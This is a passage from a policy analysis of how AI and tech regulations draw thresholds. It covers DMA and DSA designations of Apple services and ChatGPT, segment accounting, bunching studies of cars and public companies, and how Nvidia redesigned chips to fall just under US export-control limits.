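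The DMA also shows how quickly a list can miss a new kind of product. The EU adopted the law in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Generative AI is not one of the ten categories. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission had to consider changing the list in its first review of the law, published in April 2026, but left it unchanged.

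Chatbots might still fit an existing category, such as "virtual assistants". Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports that some commentators disagree, because they think that category is for software whose main purpose is to give access to other services or control connected devices, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions itself. The think tank ICLE notes that if a stand-alone AI service fits no category, its provider escapes designation regardless of its market position.

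Drawing the line by named products can lead to unequal treatment of similar products. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission will enforce the DMA against AI services that a gatekeeper has integrated into an already designated service. An assistant inside a designated search engine would then have DMA duties, while a rival with the same abilities and more users might have none because it is offered on its own website. This may be defensible in a competition law, which is concerned with companies that use one strong position to gain another, but it would be hard to justify in a law meant to collect reports about dangerous AI.

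How fast a list of products goes out of date depends on how it defines the names in it. "Web browser" is a product name, but the DMA defines it as software that lets people access and interact with web content, including browsers embedded in other software. A new product that does this is covered whatever its maker calls it. A drafter who wants a list to last should therefore define each name by function, while keeping the familiar names so that readers can look them up easily.

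### Apple's three browsers and five app stores

Once a list has a size threshold, companies and regulators can disagree about where one product ends and the next begins. The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the service has passed those thresholds in each of the last three years, the company offers it in at least three member states, and the company has either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion.

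When Apple notified the Commission in July 2023, it accepted that its app store and Safari browser on the iPhone met these thresholds. But it argued that it had five separate app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch, and three Safari browsers, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple would still have been a gatekeeper if this argument had succeeded, but the duties would not have covered the app stores and browsers on its other devices.

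Under the DMA, services in different categories are always distinct, even if a company offers them as one package. Services in the same category are distinct only if consumers or businesses use them for different purposes. A company may not separate them mainly by country or web address.

Apple therefore had to show that the versions of each product served different purposes. It told the Commission that the five stores differ in how often people visit them, the number and types of apps they offer, and their search results. It also said that developers choose which device to write for. For Safari, it argued that people browse different content on a phone than on a desktop computer, and that the iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar that the iPhone version lacked.

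The European Commission replied that these were differences between the devices. People use Safari to visit websites on both large and small screens. Its main functions were the same on all three devices, passwords and bookmarks moved between them, and developers generally built one website for all three. The Commission also quoted the line "Same Safari. Different device" from Apple's own advertising. It reasoned similarly about the stores, which all connect developers with people who want apps.

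Apple challenged the app store decision in court, but not the Safari decision. In July 2026 the EU's second-highest court ruled for the Commission (General Court, 2026). The law defines an app store by its function and doesn't mention the device, so the judges saw no reason to treat Apple's stores on different devices as separate. They accepted that the stores differed in catalogue, display and frequency of use, but found no evidence that anyone used them for different purposes. Shared contracts, accounts and branding supported this conclusion, but the judges considered the common purpose sufficient on its own, so Apple would probably have lost even if it had advertised each store under a separate name.

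The case depended on how broadly to describe a purpose. The Apple Watch store's purpose can accurately be described as "getting apps for a watch" or as "getting apps", and more data about users would not show which description is right. The judges relied on the legal definition to decide. Apple's operating systems fell under a different definition, which led to a different answer. The DMA defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of hardware or software, so the Commission treated the iPhone and iPad systems as separate services. When Apple called this inconsistent, the General Court replied that the two definitions differ.

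Treating the iPad's operating system separately left it below the user threshold. After an investigation, the Commission designated it in April 2024 under a power that covers services that are important gateways even if they fall below the thresholds. Apple could appeal against the 2026 ruling on points of law within two months and ten days of notification, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

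Apple disputed that iMessage, its messaging service, belonged in the DMA's category for messaging services. The General Court declined to decide, because the Commission had put iMessage in the category but had not designated it, and under the DMA a category alone creates no duties. An AI law could likewise define a broad category but impose duties only on the services the authority designates. Companies would then have less reason to fight over definitions in court.

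A duty to report AI products would raise the same questions as the Apple case. Suppose a chat assistant has 30 million EU users on phones and 25 million on the web, and 8 million people use both. Neither version reaches the 45 million threshold alone, but together they have 47 million different users. Under the DMA's purpose test they are one service and pass the threshold. The company's coding assistant, with 10 million users, probably has a different purpose even if it runs on the same model. But if the law defined the product as "software that answers requests in natural language", the coding assistant might count as part of the same product. The drafter has to settle this in the definition, because the company's engineers and marketers may disagree about what the product is.

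### ChatGPT's search feature under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also has a 45-million-user threshold, but its top tier covers only online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT did not clearly belong to either category. It can search the web, but it can also write a poem or explain algebra without looking anything up.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* identified the key question as whether live search was an independent service or part of something larger. For the six months to 31 March 2026 the figure was about 159.1 million, more than three times the DSA threshold for very large online search engines, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

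Lawyers also disagreed about whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, on a functional reading of the law. The legal definition, which Pinsent Masons reproduces, supports that reading because it covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format" in which they can find the information. Legislators wrote the definition before ChatGPT existed, but it was broad enough to include ChatGPT.

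On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. According to the Commission, the extra duties apply by January 2027. They include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. Search Engine Journal also lists a yearly outside audit and data access for approved researchers.

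The designation does not clearly settle whether ChatGPT's search is a separate service. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which was based on the app's social networking and not its messaging. They think the chat function might still fall under the risk assessment, because the DSA also requires a search engine to assess "related systems".

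The choice of reading makes a large difference to what OpenAI must assess. Suppose a teenager spends an evening telling ChatGPT about problems at school, without ChatGPT ever searching the web. On Stan's reading, OpenAI would not have to consider such conversations in its risk assessment, but it would if chat is a related system. The Commission's notice names ChatGPT as a whole, which slightly favours the wider reading, but the Commission justified the designation with user numbers for search alone. The first risk assessment should show which reading OpenAI has adopted and whether the Commission accepts it.

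Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said that a chatbot integrated into a social network, as Grok is, would have been classified differently. Such a chatbot comes under the DSA through the network's designation. A stand-alone chatbot with no web search might not come under the top tier, although a conversation with it could carry the same risks for the teenager.

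The label also matters under the AI Act. According to Mondaq, the EU's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises AI systems built into platforms and search engines designated under the DSA. This changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office already supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It could matter more for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day. If either built an assistant on another company's model, the designation would determine who supervised it.

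User counts are easy to dispute as well. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, so a counting method that gave a figure 4% lower would put it under the threshold. The EU does not prescribe a method. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case about the video site Stripchat, whose owner reported about 31 million users after subtracting 49% for visitors who left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the starting figure already left out most such visitors, and designated the site on the basis of about 62 million. The owner later revised its figure to about 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject a company's figures if it gave sufficient reasons.

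Counting the users of one feature is even harder for an assistant like ChatGPT, because the software often determines automatically whether to search the web. If OpenAI changed the model to answer more questions without searching, the number of search users could fall while just as many people used the product. A reporting law that covers a feature should therefore count everyone who uses the service that includes it.

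### Business segments in company accounts

Lawmakers might prefer a financial threshold, such as requiring reports from any company whose AI business earns more than a set amount. Public companies already report results by business segment, but those results may not show what AI earns. Under American accounting rules since 1998, and similar international rules, segments follow the company's own management structure. A segment is a part of the business that earns revenue and incurs costs, and whose results the chief decision-maker regularly reviews. If the chief executive receives only combined figures for cloud computing and AI, the company has no separate AI segment.

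Even a business that managers do review separately needs its own entry in the accounts only if it meets at least one of three size tests:

- its revenue, including sales to other segments, is at least 10% of all segments' combined revenue;
- its profit or loss is at least 10% of the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever total is larger;
- its assets are at least 10% of all segments' combined assets.

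Suppose a group earns $130 billion from advertising, $60 billion from cloud computing and $8 billion from AI. The AI business has 4% of the revenue and fails the revenue test. But if it loses $6 billion while the other two earn $50 billion in profit, it passes the profit-or-loss test, because its loss is more than 10% of their profit, or $5 billion. If the loss fell to $4 billion a year later, the group could stop reporting the AI business separately unless its assets were large enough. The tests are meant to show investors what matters to the group as a whole. The AI business's $8 billion in revenue is small for this group but 16 times the $500 million threshold in the state AI laws.

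Companies may also combine segments that have similar economic prospects, products, customers and methods of production and sale. A change in the American rules showed how far managers use such freedom. The earlier standard, from 1976, required figures by industry but left companies wide discretion in defining an industry, and many diversified companies reported only one industry. The new standard made them report the divisions they used internally and restate earlier years to match, so researchers could see what the old accounts had combined.

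Herrmann and Thomas (2000) compared the accounts of large American companies before and after the change and found that more than two thirds had redefined their segments. Berger and Hann (2003) found that companies reported more segments and more detailed information under the new rule. Botosan and Stanford (2005) studied companies that had described themselves as a single segment while working in several industries, and found that they had tended to hide profitable operations in industries with less competition than their main business. Berger and Hann (2007) found instead that managers tended to hide segments with relatively low abnormal profits, which might have drawn criticism from shareholders.

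The studies disagree about the motive, but both could apply to AI. A company may want to hide a profitable AI product from competitors or an expensive failure from investors. The research could identify hidden segments only in companies that revealed them in 1998, so a company whose internal reports also combined everything would still have looked like a single business.

AI figures already show this problem. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $13 billion. Microsoft had decided what to include in that figure. None of its three reporting segments at the time was an AI segment, and outsiders could not reconstruct the figure from the accounts. A law that relied on reported segments would produce AI figures only for companies that manage AI separately, not for those that spread it across their products.

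### The Federal Trade Commission's line-of-business programme

Alternatively, the authority can impose its own categories. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried this in the 1970s, after a wave of mergers had produced conglomerates whose accounts revealed little about any one industry. Its line-of-business programme required about 450 of the largest manufacturers to report sales, costs, profits and assets in more than 250 industry categories. The FTC collected data for 1974 to 1977, published totals for each industry and kept individual companies' figures confidential.

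Many companies refused to file and sued. They objected that the categories did not match their own records, that rebuilding the accounts would be expensive, and that competitors might learn their secrets. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's programme in 1978, but the agency never collected data for later years.

Economists disagreed about whether the figures were meaningful. George Benston, an accounting scholar and a leading critic, argued that companies had to use arbitrary rules to divide shared costs among lines of business, and that the prices divisions charged one another were often arbitrary too. F. M. Scherer, who headed the FTC's economics bureau in the mid-1970s, defended the programme as a way to study profits and competition industry by industry. Researchers did useful work with the data, which suggests that the figures contained real information. But a legal threshold needs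 more accurate figures than this research did, because errors that average out across thousands of lines of business can still put a particular company on the wrong side of the threshold.

Benston's objection is especially strong for AI, because a single model can serve all of a company's products. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model for its search engine, cloud service and chat assistant. The three products bring in $20 billion in revenue, of which the assistant brings in $1 billion, and the assistant has $500 million in costs of its own. If the company divides the training cost by revenue, the assistant's share is 5%, or $100 million, and it makes a profit of $400 million. If the company divides the cost by how much each product uses the model, and the assistant accounts for 60% of the use, its share is $1.2 billion and it loses $700 million. Both methods are defensible,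 so a reporting threshold should not depend on the profit of an AI product.

Measuring revenue avoids the problem of shared costs, but bundled products are still a problem. If a company adds an AI assistant to an office package and raises the monthly price from $30 to $33, its monthly AI revenue per subscriber could be $3, if the law counts only the increase, or $33, if it counts the full price of every product containing AI. With a million subscribers, the total would be $36 million or $396 million a year. As more software includes AI, the wider definition will come close to measuring the company's total revenue.

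A drafter who only needs to know whether a company can afford to comply should use total revenue, as the state laws do, since auditors already check it. To find out where a model is in use, the law can require a list of the products that run on it and the number of users of each, without requiring companies to divide their revenue by product. If the authority needs AI revenue, for instance to track the industry's growth, it should define the categories itself, as the FTC did, and specify how to treat bundles. It could then use the figures for statistics, where a rough division does less harm, and not to decide who must report.

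## How firms redesign products around a legal line

Apple tried to keep some of its services outside the Digital Markets Act by dividing them on paper. A company can also change the product itself so that it falls just outside a rule. Economists have measured this behaviour among carmakers and companies that sell shares to the public, and AI chipmakers have done it openly several times since 2022.

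### When a redesign pays

A notch is a point where a small change in a product causes a jump in legal duties. The state laws' 10^26 threshold is a notch, because a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations has no duties under them and a model trained with slightly more has several. A company near the line will redesign its product if:

R + V < D

R is the engineering cost of the redesign, V is the profit the company loses because the new version is worse, and D is the cost of the duties it avoids.

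Suppose a developer would train a model with 1.25 × 10^26 operations if there were no law. To stay at 10^26, it has to cut the run by 20%. It saves money on chips but ends up with a weaker model and fewer customers, for a net loss of $16 million. Stopping a run early takes little engineering, so R is close to zero. If the law only requires reports that cost $1 million over the model's life, the developer will train the model as planned and file them. If the law instead bans the sale of larger models in a market where the developer expects $100 million in profit, cutting the run leaves it $84 million better off than losing the market.

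Small cuts cost very little. A developer normally picks the size of run that earns it the most, and close to that size, whatever it loses in sales it nearly saves in chips. The loss then grows faster than the cut. If it grows with the square of the cut, the developer in the example loses:

V = $400 million × x²

Here x is the fraction by which the developer shortens the run. A 5% cut costs $1 million, a 20% cut $16 million and a 50% cut $100 million. Similar developers would shorten runs planned at up to about 1.05 × 10^26 operations under the reporting law, and up to 2 × 10^26 under the ban. The ban costs them 100 times as much as the reports, but the largest cut worth making is only ten times as deep.

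So even a cheap duty can cause some avoidance among companies very close to the line, although in this example an engineering cost of $1 million would be enough to prevent it. But if the law measures something customers don't pay for, V is close to zero however far a company has to move, and even companies far from the line may find a cheap duty worth avoiding.

### How economists measure bunching

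When many companies make this choice, unusually many products end up just on the favourable side of the notch. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, researchers must estimate how many products would have been there without the law. They usually sort products into narrow bins, fit a smooth curve through the bins away from the notch, and measure how far the number of products in the bin at the notch exceeds the curve.

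Suppose a researcher sorts 520 car models into 13 bins by weight, and a legal advantage begins at the heaviest bin. That bin holds 100 models and the other 12 hold 35 each. A curve fitted to the lighter bins predicts 35 models in the heaviest bin, so the excess appears to be 65. But the extra models came from the lighter bins, which would have held more without the law. Spreading all 520 models evenly gives 40 per bin, so the excess is 60, or about 12% of the models.

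A peak can have causes other than the law, since manufacturers also like round numbers and parts come in standard sizes. The evidence that the law caused it is much stronger if the peak moves when the law changes. The method also needs hundreds of products, because a curve fitted to a dozen is unreliable.

### Cars built to fit fuel-economy rules

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American policies that treat cars differently on either side of a fuel-economy threshold. One is the Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's rating falls. A carmaker pays $1,000 for each car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing for each car rated at 22.5, so raising the rating of 20,000 cars by that tenth would save it $20 million. The other is the fuel-economy label on new cars, where rounding creates similar steps. They found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely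 enough to just qualify for the better treatment. To the extent that the redesigned cars used less fuel, the changes served the purpose of the law, if only slightly.

Japan's fuel-economy standard sets easier targets for heavier cars. The target falls in steps, so a manufacturer can get a lower one by adding just enough weight to reach the next step. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year, grouped by weight into 10-kilogram bins. At each step they found more than twice as many versions as at the surrounding weights. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, with most steps 120 kilograms apart instead of 250, the peaks moved to the new steps, which preferences for round numbers or standard parts can't easily explain.

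Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made 10% of the versions heavier because of the policy, by an average of 110 kilograms. They assumed no car had moved up by more than one step, so the true increase may be larger. Their data count each version once, regardless of sales, so the 10% is a share of designs, not cars on the road. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the added weight at roughly $1 billion a year, based on estimates of how weight affects road deaths.

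American carmakers had to improve the rating their government cared about, but Japanese carmakers could also change a car's weight, which the Japanese government used only to decide how strict to be.

Thresholds don't always have this effect. Ito and Sallee cite one study that found livestock farms shrinking to stay under a size limit for federal rules, but they also cite research on the Clean Air Act, which exempts companies below a certain size in polluted counties. That research found that companies moved to counties with weaker rules, but no sign that they changed their size.

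### Companies that stay below disclosure limits

American securities law resembles AI reporting rules more closely, because many of its duties concern disclosure and internal controls. The Darden School of Business explains that companies have a reason to keep their public float low, because many of the rules exempt companies below certain levels. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, and a company can keep it low by borrowing instead of issuing shares, or by leaving more shares with insiders.

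*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) finds significant bunching around several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012, and uses it to estimate what the rules cost. This applies the formula above in reverse, because if a company accepts a loss to avoid a duty, avoiding that duty must be worth at least that much to it. In a 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, they explain that they model the trade-off between the cost of the rules and the cost of distorting how a company finances itself. If the rules cost nothing, no company would distort its finances to stay below a threshold, and there would be no bunching.

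Near the thresholds, the rules cost a company an estimated 1.2% to 1.8% of its market value, according to Columbia Business School, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million for a company worth $100 million. For the median American public company, the estimated total cost is 4.3%. These costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies, from over 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000.

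*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found a weaker response. It compared the number of companies just below the $75 million float threshold with the number a smooth curve would predict, before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened accounting rules. It found no detectable bunching from 1993 to 2002 and modest bunching from 2003 to 2015, nearly all of it before 2010. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on widespread claims that these rules are a large burden.

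Both studies found that some companies kept their measured size down to avoid disclosure duties. Their estimates of the burden are harder to reconcile, because limited bunching just below the threshold can mean either that the duties are cheap or that avoiding them is expensive. According to the $75 million study, the cost of managing float is unobservable. Ewens and his co-authors estimate it with a model of company finance, so their percentages are less certain than the bunching.

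### The 2022 chip rule and the A800

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China to slow the country's military use of AI. Exporters need a licence for chips above a technical limit, and the government has usually refused one for China. A company whose chip exceeds the limit can therefore lose a whole market, which makes D very large.

The limit uses a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP:

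TPP = T × B

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length puts both on the same scale. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, which gives the same result. When the results differ, the highest one counts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

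The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It computed as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company did the same to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. Intel made a similar change to its Gaudi 2 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* (2023).

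All of this was legal, and the companies lost little by it because buyers could partly do without fast links between chips. Slower links matter when thousands of chips work on one job, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSET reports that the government came to believe such chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

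The chip rule was easy to avoid because it covered only chips that met both conditions. A designer could fail whichever one required the smaller sacrifice. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 have the same weakness, because a developer can avoid them by staying under either the compute or the revenue threshold.

### The October 2023 rule

A year later the government removed the condition on link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the TPP limit of 4,800 and added a lower one of 1,600 for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04, just above the rule's density limit of 5.92.

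Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to discourage companies from combining several small chips to match a restricted one. If a designer split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and escape the old limit, but the new rule would still cover it because its density would remain 6.04. If the designer split it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and escape both the old limit and the new rule, but the customer would have to buy and connect four times as many chips, which is expensive. Putting the four on one circuit board before export would not help, because the rule adds up everything on a board, as CSET notes.

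Officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Removing the link-speed condition alone would have captured both chips, because each had a TPP above 4,800. The density limit matters for chips with a lower TPP.

The rule treats chips differently if a company neither designs nor markets them for data centres. The government wanted to restrict chips for training large AI models but not those for video games. CSET explains that officials and companies' lawyers decide which kind a chip is by looking at whether it has features that only a data centre needs, and at press releases and data sheets.

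| TPP and performance density | Chip for data centres | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notice to the government |
| TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Not covered |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice | Not covered |
| TPP from 1,600 to below 2,400, density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice | Not covered |

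The table shows the rules for exports to China as they stood in 2023. "Notice" means that the exporter had to tell the government before the first shipment and wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object, which could lead to a ban.

### The RTX 4090D and the H20

DIGITIMES (2023) listed the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming chip, among the Nvidia chips that the new rule affected. Its TPP of about 5,285 exceeded the limit of 4,800 for chips outside data centres. In December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China with 11% fewer processing cores, which reduced the TPP to about 4,707, 2% below the limit.

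The density of the RTX 4090D is about 7.7, well above 5.92. The chip would have needed a licence if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres, but because Nvidia marketed it for gaming, it needed neither a licence nor a notice. Buyers could still use it as they liked, and workshops in China had reportedly already begun rebuilding RTX 4090 cards to fit into servers.

The H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia also built for China, has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 where the table's third row begins. The fourth row would cover it if its density were at least 3.2, but it is about 2.9. Nvidia kept the density low by using a full-sized H100 die with much of its computing capacity switched off, because the unused silicon still counts toward the area in the density calculation.

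The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the 2023 rule dropped the earlier limit on link speed and set none on memory speed. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, and it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the main version of the H100. Fast memory matters a great deal for running models, because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. The H20 was therefore more valuable than one would expect from its TPP, especially as developers came to rely more on inference compute.

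| Chip for China | Limit the company designed it to avoid | Its own figure | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | All of the A100's computing speed |
| H800 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | A TPP of about 15,800 |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,707 | A density of about 7.7 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and about 2.9 | Fast memory and full-speed links |

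In each case Nvidia cut the quantity that the rule measured and left other quantities unchanged where it could. The RTX 4090D and H20 are so close to their legal limits that chance is an unlikely explanation. Observers can detect this kind of avoidance without statistical methods because Nvidia sold separate versions for one country and published their specifications.

The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 without changing the published limits. It told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip with similar memory or link speed, now needed a licence. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. That summer the administration said it would grant licences.

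### The chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the government set a licensing threshold to fit existing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of licences to export chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its two examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Adding a limit on memory bandwidth closes the gap that had made the H20 attractive.

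A limit of 21,000 could have encouraged companies to build new chips with a TPP of 20,900 for China. The rule removes that incentive by limiting the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. For each product, an exporter may also send China at most half the computing power it has shipped to American customers, so a chip sold only in China cannot qualify. Applicants have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that a 25% tariff applies to advanced chips that pass through the United States en route to customers elsewhere.

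By then, some of the avoidance no longer involved the chip's design. A Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in another country's data centre, as CSET had pointed out in 2023. The rules covered shipments of chips to certain countries and companies, and renting a chip did not involve shipping it. The government addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Connected sites that operate as one count together. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because buyers there might pass chips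 on.

The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The limit is therefore far below what a company would want for training a frontier model, and a customer trying to stay under it by splitting the work among unconnected data centres would need a great many of them.

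The new rule also has an exception that depends on a description of use. It exempts computing that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people. Holland & Knight explains that the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and that someone has to file a report. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, so to check the exemption an inspector would have to look at what is running on them. The gaming label on the RTX 4090D, by contrast, came with a physical difference that a laboratory could measure.

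The rules took much longer to change than the products. Nvidia had the A800 ready about a month after the 2022 rule appeared, and the government took a year to respond. The letter about the H20 came about a year and a half after the 2023 rule, and the rule on rented chips came three years after CSET's warning.

### What carries over to AI models

A developer has much less reason to avoid a reporting threshold than Nvidia had to avoid a sales ban. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost around $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The reporting duty in the earlier example costs $1 million, less than 1% of that. A developer that has just spent $140 million on a model is unlikely to make it noticeably worse to avoid reporting it.

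The motive is stronger at the EU's threshold. A run of 10^25 operations would cost $14 million at the same price, and the duties above that line go well beyond reporting. If those duties cost $3 million, they would add more than a fifth to the cost of training. A company may also worry about what could follow a report, such as an inspection or bad publicity, and would include that in D.

V can also be close to zero for models, if a company shortens the main training run and makes up for it with distillation or inference compute, which the legal total largely leaves out. This would resemble the H20, with its low TPP and fast memory, and also the Japanese cars, since the company would be changing a quantity that the law uses only for sorting. The public loses a report whenever a developer stays under the line, but the product is less dangerous only if the developer trains a weaker model and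 doesn't make up the difference elsewhere.

Firms could sometimes avoid a rule without any engineering. A developer that estimates compute from its hardware could assume that the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%, which would lower its estimate from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24. A chip exporter would struggle to do this under the January rule, because a laboratory tests the chips.

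The public-float studies are most relevant to the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, which also depends on a company's accounts. Suppose a developer with a frontier model expects $505 million in revenue this year, and the heavier duties would cost it $3 million next year. It could postpone $6 million in sales from December to January, avoiding those duties for a year and losing little more than some interest. A fast-growing developer could not repeat this for long. Few companies have both a frontier model and revenue near $500 million, so the total effect would be small.

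All of the evidence of redesign here comes from cars, company finances and chips. It includes no case of a developer sizing or labelling an AI model to avoid a reporting threshold, so it can only support a prediction about what developers might do. A year after the EU adopted the AI Act, xAI released Grok 4, which was far above the EU's threshold. This gives some reason to expect little avoidance by the largest companies, but it isn't evidence about smaller developers whose planned models are close to the threshold.

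Public data could hardly reveal avoidance by those developers. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that took 9.5 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Errors of that size would flatten any peak in the number of models just below 10^25. Developers may have kept some of Epoch's 22 borderline models small on purpose, but it is equally possible that they couldn't afford to make any of them larger. A small model distilled from a large one also looks the same whether the company wanted lower running costs or fewer legal duties.

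If the European Commission raises the 10^25 threshold, researchers could better test whether companies are avoiding the rule by checking whether new models cluster below the new line, as Japanese cars did after 2009. They would need accurate compute figures for models on both sides of the line. The Commission does not routinely receive figures for models below it, because their providers have nothing to notify, so it would have to ask for estimates from developers that the rule does not cover.

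## Writing rules that survive redesign and technical change

Lawmakers can close many gaps without such data because the gaps are visible in the wording of a definition. A definition may miss a model that is derived from a larger one or modified by a second company, work that a group divides among several companies, or a service that changes its name or form. Existing laws contain clauses to cover most of these cases, but each clause either covers harmless products too or makes it harder for a company to predict its duties.

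### Distilled models

New York passed a clause on distilled models in 2025 and removed it about three months after the governor signed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill priced compute at average American cloud rates. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-eighth of the 10^26 threshold.

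Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the distillation clause was meant to make the law cover companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly used distillation. But the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that had distilled ten models at $6 million each would have spent only $60 million and had no duties. The clause would have had more effect on a company that had already spent over $100 million on large models. If that company distilled a small version for $8 million, it would have needed a safety protocol for that version and had to report incidents involving it.

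The definition of distillation had other gaps. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A developer that used the large model to score the small one's attempts, as in reinforcement learning, could have argued that the clause didn't apply. The clause also covered only one step of distillation, so a model distilled from an already distilled model did not count.

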